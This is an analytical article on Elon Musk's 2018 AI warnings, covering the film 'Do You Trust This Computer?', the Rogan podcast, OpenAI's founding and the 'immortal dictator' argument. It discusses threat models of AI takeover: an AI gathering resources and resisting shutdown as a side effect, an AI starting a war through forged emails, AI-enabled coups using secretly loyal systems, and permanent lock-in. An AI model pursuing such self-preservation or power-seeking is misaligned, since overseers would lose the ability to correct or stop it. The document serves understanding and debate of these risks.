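# Elon Musk's 2018 AI warnings in "Do You Trust This Computer?" and on Joe Rogan's podcast

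## What Musk had said and done about AI before April 2018

In April 2018 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, warned in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* that a superintelligent AI could become an "immortal dictator". In September he told the podcast host Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but had failed and become more fatalistic. People still cite both appearances because Musk, one of the world's best-known businessmen, was describing AI as a threat to humanity more than four years before ChatGPT, and because he had helped found the company that later released it.

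Musk was talking about machines that nobody had built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. Superintelligence, which Musk calls "digital superintelligence", is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, so a war that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count.

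The worry predated Musk's warnings. Around the time of his first ones, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies these risks, explained the usual argument in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. A capable enough AI would make and carry out its own plans to reach some goal. People find it very hard to write down a goal that captures everything they value, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody switching the machine off. So the AI would gather resources and protect itself, and humanity could die out as a side effect. The argument doesn't assume that the AI is malicious or that AGI is near. Muehlhauser expected AGI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to start early because he thought the safety work would take decades. He also reported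 a survey of the most-cited AI scientists, who on average gave "existential catastrophe" a probability of 8% and an outcome that was good on balance 40%.

### AI in early 2018

The best-known AI systems of the time played games. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Other neural networks (programs that learn from examples) could label the contents of a photograph or translate a text passably. On 31 January 2018 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory OpenAI, reviewed the field's achievements in an email to Musk, which OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He counted only two major demonstrations of working systems in five years: AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and OpenAI's bot for one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That bot had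 beaten the world's best players in August 2017. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that an opponent could still exploit it "by playing weirdly".

AI systems could not yet hold a real conversation. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, had told Musk in February 2016 that researchers were "doing pretty badly with language", and in July 2017 he listed convincing chatbots among the advances he expected within three years. In December 2018 Sam Altman, also a co-founder, was still hoping for "a good dialogue bot" the following year. So when Musk spoke of digital superintelligence, his listeners had little to compare it with except science-fiction robots and voice assistants such as Siri.

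Musk was hearing bolder forecasts in private. In a July 2017 email from the same collection that OpenAI published, Sutskever predicted that in as little as four years the laboratory could have enough computing power for a single overnight experiment to have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within a decade. Both men were asking for money, and Sutskever's email also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. Still, such messages help explain why Musk sounded so much more urgent than the AI systems shown in public seemed to justify.

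### The first warnings and the first money

Musk began warning publicly about AI well before those emails. On 2 August 2014 he recommended on Twitter *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. He, the actor Ashton Kutcher and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had already invested $40 million together in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on where AI was going.

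On 24 October 2014, at a centenary event of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's aeronautics department, an audience member asked Musk whether he planned to go into AI. His answer included a line that became well known, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and he compared AI developers to the man in the stories who trusts his pentagram and holy water to control the demon. His full answer, transcribed in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, was more hesitant. He called AI the "biggest existential threat" only as a guess, and said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that regulators should keep watch over the technology, perhaps both within countries and across borders. Three days later, Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that he had called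 for an international regulatory framework, which was a firmer position than he had expressed.

In January 2015 Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, to run a worldwide grant program for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) carried the announcement of 15 January. Musk presented the gift as a sign that he agreed with the many leading AI researchers who had just signed an open letter on safety. Most of the money was for technical AI work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research center on existential risk that Musk advised. With extra funds from the Open Philanthropy Project, the institute spread its grants over 37 projects. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study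 of how people could keep "meaningful human control" over AI weapons, and $1.5 million for a research center to be run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge.

Musk also testified in 2026 that he had met President Obama in 2015 because he "really just wanted to warn him about AI". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that the opposing lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone except Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. The account of the meeting's purpose so far relies on Musk's word, while his 2014 remarks and 2015 donation were reported at the time.

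### Why he helped to found OpenAI

In December 2015, a year after comparing AI developers to summoners of demons, Musk joined Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others in announcing OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. He reasoned that somebody would build AGI anyway, and that it would be Google. Altman had made the same argument to him in an email of 25 May 2015, which became public in later litigation. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

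Musk has since traced OpenAI's founding to a quarrel with his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes what he told the court: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'." Page meant someone who favors humans over digital forms of life. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes more of the testimony, in which Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine so long as the AI survived. This account rests on Musk's memory of a private argument, and the date is uncertain. Musk puts it in 2015, while Walter Isaacson's biography of him puts it in 2013. Musk's fear of Google is better documented. In a February 2016 email, which OpenAI published, he wrote that DeepMind's chance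 of creating what he called "a deep mind" was rising every year and would likely pass 10% within two or three years.

OpenAI responded to one company's lead in AI by sharing its work. Musk argued that open-source AI would keep any one company from controlling the technology. He did not dwell on the drawback that a second strong laboratory gives the first one a reason to hurry. He also hedged through Neuralink, the brain-implant company he co-founded in 2016. In court, he described its goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis".

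### The speech to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk took questions from Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Sandoval asked, grinning, whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk said that robots would do everything better than people. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017), published the same day, quotes him as also calling AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization".

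By now Musk was arguing for regulation as well as warning about AI. He said governments usually write rules only after a technology has visibly hurt people. That works tolerably for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, he said, because none of those endangers civilization as a whole, but a government that waits for an AI disaster may have no chance to learn from it. He also argued that if a company pauses to check its AI, shareholders will tell it that its rivals are moving faster, so only a regulator can make every team pause together. OpenAI was one of those teams, although Musk meant it as a counterweight.

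In his example of harm, an AI told to raise the value of defense investments might start a war using hacking, fake news and forged emails. The AI would not need to hate anyone to do this, so the example is a simple case of the side-effect argument that Muehlhauser had set out.

Some of the governors doubted that they should regulate a technology still in development. Musk replied that government should first gain "insight" into the state of research, and that awareness would lead to fear, according to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), an NPR report. The report also cites Maureen Dowd's *Vanity Fair* profile of Musk, which said critics thought he was polishing his brand and that the warnings were part of a sales strategy. Musk told the governors that he had access to the most advanced AI. Nobody in the room could check this, but the OpenAI emails support at least part of it.

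### Leaving OpenAI's board

On 20 February 2018, six weeks before the film, OpenAI (2018) announced in *OpenAI supporters* that Musk would leave its board but continue to donate and advise. It said that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". Huddleston (2018) reported the same reason the next day in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*.

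OpenAI gave a different account in 2024, saying that the founders had concluded by mid-2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and that Musk had demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and the post of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman refused in September, partly because they feared an "AGI dictatorship". On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that unless things improved he would "publicly reduce" his association with it. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had lost confidence and "didn't want to be associated with something he couldn't control", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

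Musk replies that his control would have been temporary. In court he compared it to his stake in Tesla, which shrank from a majority to around 15% as the company grew, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. His email of September 2017 partly supports this. OpenAI's summary quotes him as saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and the sentence in the email continues, "but this will change quickly". He also describes a later board of sixteen on which he would have a quarter of the influence. OpenAI responds that it had no assurance he would ever give up his majority.

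No court has settled the matter. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The two explanations of his departure are more compatible than the lawyers suggest. At his farewell meeting Musk told OpenAI's staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, so the conflict of interest was real, and the failed negotiation had helped cause it.

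### The dispute with Steven Pinker

A week after leaving the board, Musk was arguing on Twitter with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist whose new book, *Enlightenment Now*, made the case for human progress. On *Geek's Guide to the Galaxy*, a *Wired* podcast, Pinker had compared the fear of AI to the panic over the Y2K bug, the date error that many people expected to cripple computers on 1 January 2000. He also doubted that Musk meant what he said. NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* quotes him as saying that if Musk were serious "he'd stop building those self-driving cars". Pinker also called Musk the world's "most energetic purveyor" of the technology he warned against.

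Musk replied on 27 February 2018, complaining that even Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and general AI, which "*literally* has a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". A utility function is a formal statement of what a system tries to maximize. If it is open-ended, the job is never finished, whereas a car's software has finished when the car arrives. Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker*, sided with Musk and called Pinker's remark about cars "deeply silly".

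Musk was right about the cars, since a program can steer well without having plans of its own. But his "literally" described a machine that did not exist, and Pinker criticized that weakness when an interviewer asked him about the distinction. In *Steven Pinker Interview + Could robots be counselors?*, C C reposted his answer on a web forum. Pinker said general AI is "probably an incoherent concept", because intelligence makes sense only relative to particular goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. This is a fair objection to anyone who imagines intelligence as a single scale on which machines rise until they pass us. It has less force against the definition in Muehlhauser's article, under which a system qualifies if it can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, because we can test that job by job without a theory of intelligence.

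Pinker also argued more broadly, in an essay adapted from the book, that moaning about doom does not make the world safer. He placed killer robots in a long line of predicted apocalypses, after overpopulation and resource shortages. *A detailed critique of one section*, a hostile reply by a researcher of existential threats, accused the book's chapter on that subject of cherry-picking data and misquoting sources. The cars were a weak example for Pinker's charge of hypocrisy. A stronger one was that between 2015 and 2017 Musk had put about $38 million into a laboratory that was trying to build AGI.

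## The documentary of April 2018 and the "immortal dictator" argument

*Do You Trust This Computer?* opened in Los Angeles on 5 April 2018, six weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board. Its director, Chris Paine, had made *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006) and a sequel about the race between Tesla, Nissan and General Motors. The 78-minute film includes dozens of interviews. Among the interviewees are Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; the futurist Ray Kurzweil; Jonathan Nolan, a producer of the television series *Westworld*; and Shivon Zilis, who had acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. The film covers surgical robots, lost jobs, autonomous weapons and Facebook's news feed before turning to superintelligence. Paine dedicated it to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had also warned about AI and had died three weeks earlier.

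Musk paid to make the film free to stream from Thursday midnight to Saturday midnight that week. BroadwayWorld carried his statement, which was milder than anything he says in the film. He said AI would affect people's lives in ways they couldn't imagine, "some scary, some good", and that he wanted a lot of people to see the film.

### Musk's claims in the film

Musk speaks in thirteen short passages of *Do You Trust This Computer?*, according to The Film Collaborative's dialogue list. Several concern DeepMind, which he describes as "absolutely focused" on creating digital superintelligence. He exaggerates its progress, saying that its system "can win at any game" and already beats all the original Atari games. DeepMind did not announce a program that outscored its human benchmark on all 57 of the standard Atari test games until 2020.

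Musk explains how AI could kill everyone with a memorable version of the side-effect argument from Muehlhauser's article. He says the AI would destroy humanity "as a matter of course", as road builders destroy an anthill without hating ants. The comparison shows well that a far more powerful side can destroy a weaker one through indifference alone. It leaves out that people, unlike the ants, will design the more powerful side, so whether it holds depends on whether they can give the AI goals that include human welfare. Russell raises that difficulty just before Musk speaks, with the example of an AI that sets out to cure cancer and does so in a way that conflicts with other things people care about.

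Musk also says that DeepMind's AI has "administrator-level access" to Google's servers so that it can save energy in the data centers, and that this could be "an unintentional Trojan horse". With a small software update, he says, the AI could take over the whole Google system and look at everyone's data. In July 2016, DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At that stage the system recommended settings and human operators applied them. In August 2018, four months after the film, DeepMind announced that the system now adjusted the cooling equipment directly, within safety limits, and that operators could take back control at any time. Musk's claim went well beyond what DeepMind had described, because running the cooling plant does not give a program administrator's rights over the computers that hold people's email. He was right about the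 direction, though, since engineers first let the program advise them and then, once it had worked well, let it control the equipment.

Musk's shortest prediction, "We have five years," is the hardest to test because nobody in the film explains what happens in five years. He then says that digital superintelligence will happen in his lifetime, "one hundred percent". If he meant that it would arrive by April 2023, he was wrong. It still did not exist in December 2026, although AI systems had by then far surpassed everything in the film. But Musk was 46, and if he expected superintelligence within five years, he had little reason to add that it would happen in his lifetime. The line also follows a remark by the physicist Max Tegmark that if making AI beneficial takes 20 years of work, the work should start today. Musk may therefore have meant the time left to prepare. That prediction would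 have been somewhat better, since by 2023 several companies were racing to build AGI, including xAI, which OpenAI says Musk started that March. David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, makes a more specific forecast in the film, that within three to five years a computer will learn by itself how to understand.

Musk's proposed solution is for people to merge with AI, an idea he explained at more length to Rogan. In the film he says only that AI must not be "the Other" and that people will have to merge with it or "be left behind". He adds that he could be wrong and is open to a better path.

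### The closing speech

The film's last spoken words are Musk's "immortal dictator" passage. He begins by recommending the "least scary future" he can think of, one in which "we have at least democratized AI", by which he means advanced AI in the hands of many people. He argues that if one company or a small group develops "god-like digital super intelligence", it can take over the world. He adds, "At least when there's an evil dictator, that human is going to die." An AI, he says, would live forever, and then there would be "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape".

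Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Somebody will build a superintelligence.
2. If only one company or small group has it, that group can take over the world.
3. A human dictator's rule ends, at the latest, when the dictator dies.
4. An AI does not die.
5. So a dictatorship founded on superintelligence would never end.

In step 2 the dictator is a group of people ruling through an AI, but by step 4 it is the AI itself, which is a different danger. If people rule through an AI, they still grow old, and the AI's immortality matters only if it keeps enforcing their wishes after they die or finds a way to keep them alive. Its builders must also have solved the problem of making a superintelligence obey. If the AI rules on its own account, its builders have failed to solve that problem and are as powerless as everyone else.

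Musk's remedy of spreading AI among many owners addresses only the danger from people. It makes it harder for one owner to dominate the rest, but it doesn't make any of the AIs obedient.

### How much difference death makes

Musk treats the death of dictators as humanity's main protection against them. An example with invented numbers shows how much protection it gives. Suppose a dictator's rule has a 5% chance of ending in any year, including 2 percentage points from the chance that he dies. If the risk stays constant, the expected length of his rule is one divided by the yearly risk: 1/0.05, or 20 years. If he were immortal, the risk would fall to 3% and the expected length would rise to 1/0.03, or about 33 years. He would still have less than a 5% chance of ruling for a century. For an even chance of ruling for a thousand years, the yearly risk from coups, revolts, wars and everything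 else would have to fall from 3% to about 0.07%.

The split in the example is close to the actual split among the most entrenched rulers. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines how autocrats other than monarchs left power between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for twenty years or more, 31% died in office, 24% were removed by revolts and 10% by coups. Among long-serving rulers who had concentrated power in their own hands, 40% died in office.

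Death matters less for dictators in general. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, fitted a statistical model to databases of political leaders to estimate how long authoritarian rulers would last if they did not age. In the podcast episode *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), published a few weeks after the film, he said they would last about four years longer than the average of around twelve. He said most dictators are brought down by the dangerous people around them. This is compatible with the higher figures for deaths in office, because a ruler who has survived twenty years has usually got rid of his rivals. Sandberg's average is therefore only partly reassuring, since the argument about permanent dictatorship requires only one ruler who could keep power indefinitely. The economist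 Bryan Caplan, an earlier guest on the same podcast, guessed that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia.

A dictatorship also tends to survive its dictator's death, usually with his party or his generals carrying on. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor looked at all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reported that the regime survived through the following year in 87% of cases. Most changes of leader create an opening for regime change, but death in office does not, according to Kendall-Taylor's *When Dictators Die*. So step 3 of Musk's argument is weaker than it sounds.

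Caplan would reply that a regime can survive its founder and still lose its totalitarian character. In an extract from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib, 2005), he points out that after Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began moving toward a market economy. Caplan therefore calls succession the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity. This is a better reason than Musk's for thinking an immortal dictator would be something new, since an AI that never handed over power would never have to rely on a less committed successor.

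### How AI could remove the other dangers

Coups, revolts or foreign rivals could still end an immortal dictatorship, so the argument holds only if AI would also eliminate those threats, and there is a serious case that it could.

A coup needs soldiers or officials who turn on the ruler. A revolt needs crowds, but Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that once the crowds are in the street, the outcome depends on the elite, and typically on whether the security forces still protect the ruler. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, whereas an army and civil service of obedient AIs would not. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without the cooperation that coups have so far needed. It singles out AI systems built to be loyal to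 a single leader, secret loyalties that inspectors fail to detect, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. Technology that makes it easier to seize power this way would also help a ruler stay in power.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had already examined how long such power could last. Lock-in is a state in which one set of rulers or values can no longer be displaced. They argue that an institution run by AGI could store a detailed digital record of its founders' values, keep copies in many places, and correct errors by comparing the copies. It could also check the AIs that run it against this record and reset any that drifted. In principle this solves Caplan's succession problem, because each new official is as committed as the first. They conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps far longer.

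Their argument depends heavily on two conditions. The builders must be able to make AIs that faithfully pursue the goals they are given, and the institution must be strong enough that no outsider can overthrow it. Caplan reached the second condition through a different argument. As long as free countries exist, he argued, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders see them, which demoralizes those leaders. A single totalitarian world government would not have this problem. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, in summarizing his views, adds that better surveillance, control of behavior and longer-lived leaders could also help make such a regime stable.

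Nobody can estimate the probability well. Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Even the lower figure is not negligible for something irreversible. Musk was right that a superintelligence could make tyranny permanent, but he did not mention the main reason, which is that the ruler would no longer need anyone's consent.

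### What it costs to spread AI widely

Democratized AI was OpenAI's founding idea, and Altman had proposed it to Musk before the laboratory existed. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* quotes a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

Nick Bostrom, whose book had impressed Musk in 2014, examined the idea a year before the film in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He quoted Musk's view that the best defense against the misuse of AI is to give it to as many people as possible, and agreed with part of it, since one developer is less likely to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI if everyone can use the same algorithms. The exception is if the last step to superintelligence is one clever idea added to shared knowledge,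 because openness then gives a small unknown group a better chance of taking that step.

Musk's remedy in the film would make the race closer. Suppose a team has a working superintelligence but needs another six months to build and test the means of controlling it. If it has a long lead, it can wait. If a dozen others are just behind, waiting means handing the lead to somebody less careful, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. The same applies if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The remedy would therefore add to a pressure Musk had described himself, when he told the governors that competition would keep any company from pausing alone.

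Bostrom doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check and so limit the damage a single rogue AI could do. He observes that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same published code may also share a flaw and fail together. He imagines a less dangerous arrangement in which AIs compete for human customers as companies do, but he thinks it would probably need a state strong enough to enforce the law on them.

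Bostrom thinks some form of worldwide coordination may be needed if a future technology makes attack much easier than defense. But Caplan warns that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could make totalitarianism more likely, and he considers totalitarianism the greater threat. How widely to spread AI depends partly on whether one fears catastrophe or totalitarianism more, and the film presents only Musk's side.

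Musk had doubts in private. In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download and adapt, found that developers still have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced ones openly. It recommends basing release on a risk assessment, with different degrees of openness for different models.

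### The warning that Musk received

Before the film came out, two of Musk's colleagues had applied the dictator argument to him. On 20 September 2017, during the negotiations over a for-profit OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman sent him an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship", and said they shared that fear. For the same reason, they objected to giving OpenAI a structure in which Musk himself could become a dictator if he wanted to.

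They did not accuse him of planning it. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they worried that he would change his mind once the company came close. As evidence they cited the negotiation, in which he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also telling them that he hated being a chief executive. He had apparently also said that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They answered that once a company is really on track to AGI, it matters more than any individual who might leave. They also asked Altman in the email why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his "political goals".

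Musk replied within ten minutes that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying at the nonprofit. The court-record copy in Internal Tech Emails matches the one OpenAI published. His plan for a larger board, sent a week earlier, gives his side some support, because he wrote that if everyone else they had invited to join was truly against them, "we should probably lose". But the plan also required all but one of the existing directors to approve any new member, which would have given a founder with a few seats considerable power over who joined.

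Musk's lawyers have since said that OpenAI and Microsoft were exploiting his donations to build "a for-profit monopoly", according to a court filing quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Each side has thus accused the other of seeking the concentrated power that Musk describes in the film. The 2017 email is the stronger version of the argument because it concerned an actual share structure and a person whose good intentions its writers did not dispute.

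### How reviewers received the film

Critics complained mainly that Paine had let the people building AI talk about its future as if they had no control over it. Vice's *'Do You Trust This Computer' Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* asked why things had to happen the way the interviewees described, when they were "in the best position to do something about it". It pointed out that Rana el Kaliouby shows schoolchildren how her company's software reads their faces, but nobody mentions that the company was developing it to target consumers. It also noted that Sean Gourley predicts that machines will displace workers without being asked about his own firm, whose first customers included Walmart and the CIA's investment arm.

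The dialogue list supports much of this. Nolan says of technology that "we can't slow it down, we can't stop it", and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, asked in effect whether to worry about machines beyond human control, is "not sure it's going to help". Russell and Tegmark are exceptions, since both call for a change of direction and discuss an open letter against autonomous weapons. Musk is a stranger case because he never mentions regulation in the finished film, though he had urged America's governors to regulate AI nine months earlier. A caption just before the dedication to Hawking describes AI as a multi-billion-dollar industry "with almost no regulations", but viewers are left to draw their own conclusions.

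The more favorable reviewers liked the film as a primer. The Los Angeles Times review, *'Do You Trust This Computer?' lays out a scary case*, called it "engaging and alarming" and a lively introduction to "probably the most important public issue of our time", but also "breezy to a fault", with little new for anyone who already followed the subject.

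## The Joe Rogan episode of September 2018 and Musk's fatalism

On the night of 6 September 2018, five months after the film, Musk talked for about two and a half hours with Joe Rogan, a comedian who hosts one of the world's most popular podcasts. Most headlines were about the marijuana Musk smoked on camera. He had sounded alarmed in the film, but with Rogan he sounded resigned and spoke of his campaign for regulation in the past tense.

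Published versions of the conversation differ. A long transcript by The Singju Post attributes the first "Nobody listened" to Rogan, while Big Think's report on the episode and TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* attribute "Nobody listened" to Musk. The transcript also has Musk say "You ever met with Obama". Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors* has "I even met with Obama", which makes better sense.

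### What Musk told Rogan

Rogan asked Musk whether AI was one of his main worries. Musk said it was, though "less of a worry than it used to be", mostly because he was "taking more of a fatalistic attitude". He said AI was "not necessarily bad" but "definitely going to be outside of human control". TimesLIVE reported that he was no longer fearful about AI, which overstates what he said.

Musk then said that people would find it very tempting to use AI as a weapon, and that on the "on-ramp to serious AI" the danger would mostly be humans using it against each other. Big Think left out the qualification about the on-ramp and reported that for Musk the main danger wasn't AI turning against humans. That makes it sound as if he had abandoned his older fear, when he only thought another danger would probably come first.

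Rogan also asked when a machine would be able to decide for itself whether to protect itself from people. Musk gave no date, although in the film he had said "We have five years". Instead, he said that a company is already a "cybernetic collective" of people and machines, and that everyone who types a question into Google helps to program it. He called humanity the "biological bootloader for AI", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. He expected the human share of the world's intelligence to keep shrinking until it was very small.

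Musk offered little other argument that people must lose control, and proportions alone don't determine who is in charge. A few hundred legislators can govern millions of people because most of those people accept the law. Whether AIs would likewise accept human direction depends on the goals people manage to give them, a difficulty Stuart Russell had raised in the film.

### The seat-belt argument and the insight committee

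When Rogan asked what had made him fatalistic, Musk said he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and "This was futile." He said the usual way of making rules would fail. After a new technology causes damage or death, there is an outcry, then an investigation, and years pass before a committee looks into it and officials write rules. As an example, he said carmakers fought seat belts for more than a decade although the figures were "extremely obvious", and regulators insisted on them only after many people had died. With AI, he said, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous." Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI* reports him as saying that we can't wait ten years "to the point" of danger, which misses his argument, because his ten years begin when the danger appears.

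He had the history about right. Ford offered lap belts as an option on its 1956 models, and the federal rule requiring belts in new cars took effect in January 1968. No state made people wear them until New York passed a law in 1984.

Musk wanted the committee to come at the start of the process. A government body would "gain insight before you do oversight", and could propose rules once its members understood the technology. He had suggested much the same to the governors in 2017. The request was modest, since the committee would ban nothing and might conclude that no rules were needed.

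Seat belts are an odd example to support a committee, though. By Musk's own account, regulators were slow because the manufacturers resisted, and the evidence had been clear for years. If AI companies resisted as carmakers did, a committee would inform the government but wouldn't make it regulate any faster. Musk had given the governors a better reason, that an AI disaster might leave nobody able to learn from it. Guarding against that would require giving somebody the power to act before a disaster, which Musk didn't ask for on the podcast.

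Rogan wanted Musk to handle AI instead of the government. "I don't have the power to regulate other companies," Musk replied. Rogan then wondered whether the companies could agree on limits among themselves. Musk answered that question on another visit to the show, which Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes. He said that without a referee, "the inmates are running the asylum". He wanted an agency like the ones that oversee aviation and medicines, and he thought companies were more likely to capture an industry body than a government one.

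### Did nobody listen?

Musk contradicted himself on this within the episode, saying of Obama, "He certainly listened." Muehlhauser (2021) left those words out of his transcription in *Musk's non-missing mood*, which makes Obama seem like one of the people who ignored the warning. Musk repeated in April 2023 that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation. Fortune (2023) noted that the two had dined in San Francisco in February 2015.

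Obama's administration did study the subject. In October 2016, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* discussed superintelligence and concluded that general AI was at least decades away and that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. It also recommended that a subcommittee of officials monitor progress in AI and report milestones to the administration's leaders, which is close to what Musk was asking for. A second report, in December, dealt with automation and jobs.

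Congress had also begun to act on AI. In December 2017 members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI, but it didn't pass. On 13 August 2018, less than a month before the podcast, a defense law created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. With fifteen members and a duty to report, it was formally an insight committee, but Congress asked it how the United States could advance AI for national security, whereas Musk had wanted AI to slow down. Its members later chose Eric Schmidt as their chair. He was a former chief executive of Google, the company Musk feared most.

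Many AI researchers had heard Musk's warnings and thought he was wrong. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After Musk's speech to the governors, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked in an interview with *TechCrunch* what behavior Musk wanted to change. Brooks argued that a regulation does nothing unless it applies to something that exists, and he suggested starting with self-driving Teslas. This is a good objection to writing rules in 2017, but it doesn't apply to the insight committee, whose job would have been to find out whether there was anything to regulate.

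So plenty of people had listened to Musk, but nobody had done what he asked. By September 2018, no government had tried to slow the development of AI.

### Merging with AI

Musk's proposed solution was for humans to merge with AI. He told Rogan that the "merge scenario" was "probably the best for us" and that it was the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company. He described the brain as two layers: a limbic system that supplies drives and emotions, and a cortex that does the thinking, mostly to satisfy them. AI would be a third layer. He said people are already cyborgs because they use their phones to store information and calculate, but the connection is a "tiny straw" because typing with thumbs is slow. A fast enough connection, he said, would keep the AI from becoming a separate being. Anyone who wanted one could have it, and if billions of people did, the future would reflect "the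 sum of human will".

The comparison with the cortex is better than it first looks, because the cortex serves the limbic system despite being cleverer. But the two evolved in the same body and die with it. An AI layer would run on hardware that a company owns and updates, and if the AI were far more capable than its user, a faster connection wouldn't by itself make it serve that user.

It is also unclear whether thumbs are the bottleneck. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at only about ten bits of information per second, whatever the task. They predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer at about that speed with or without an implant. Muehlhauser was also skeptical, for reasons he found in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but he was glad that Musk was trying.

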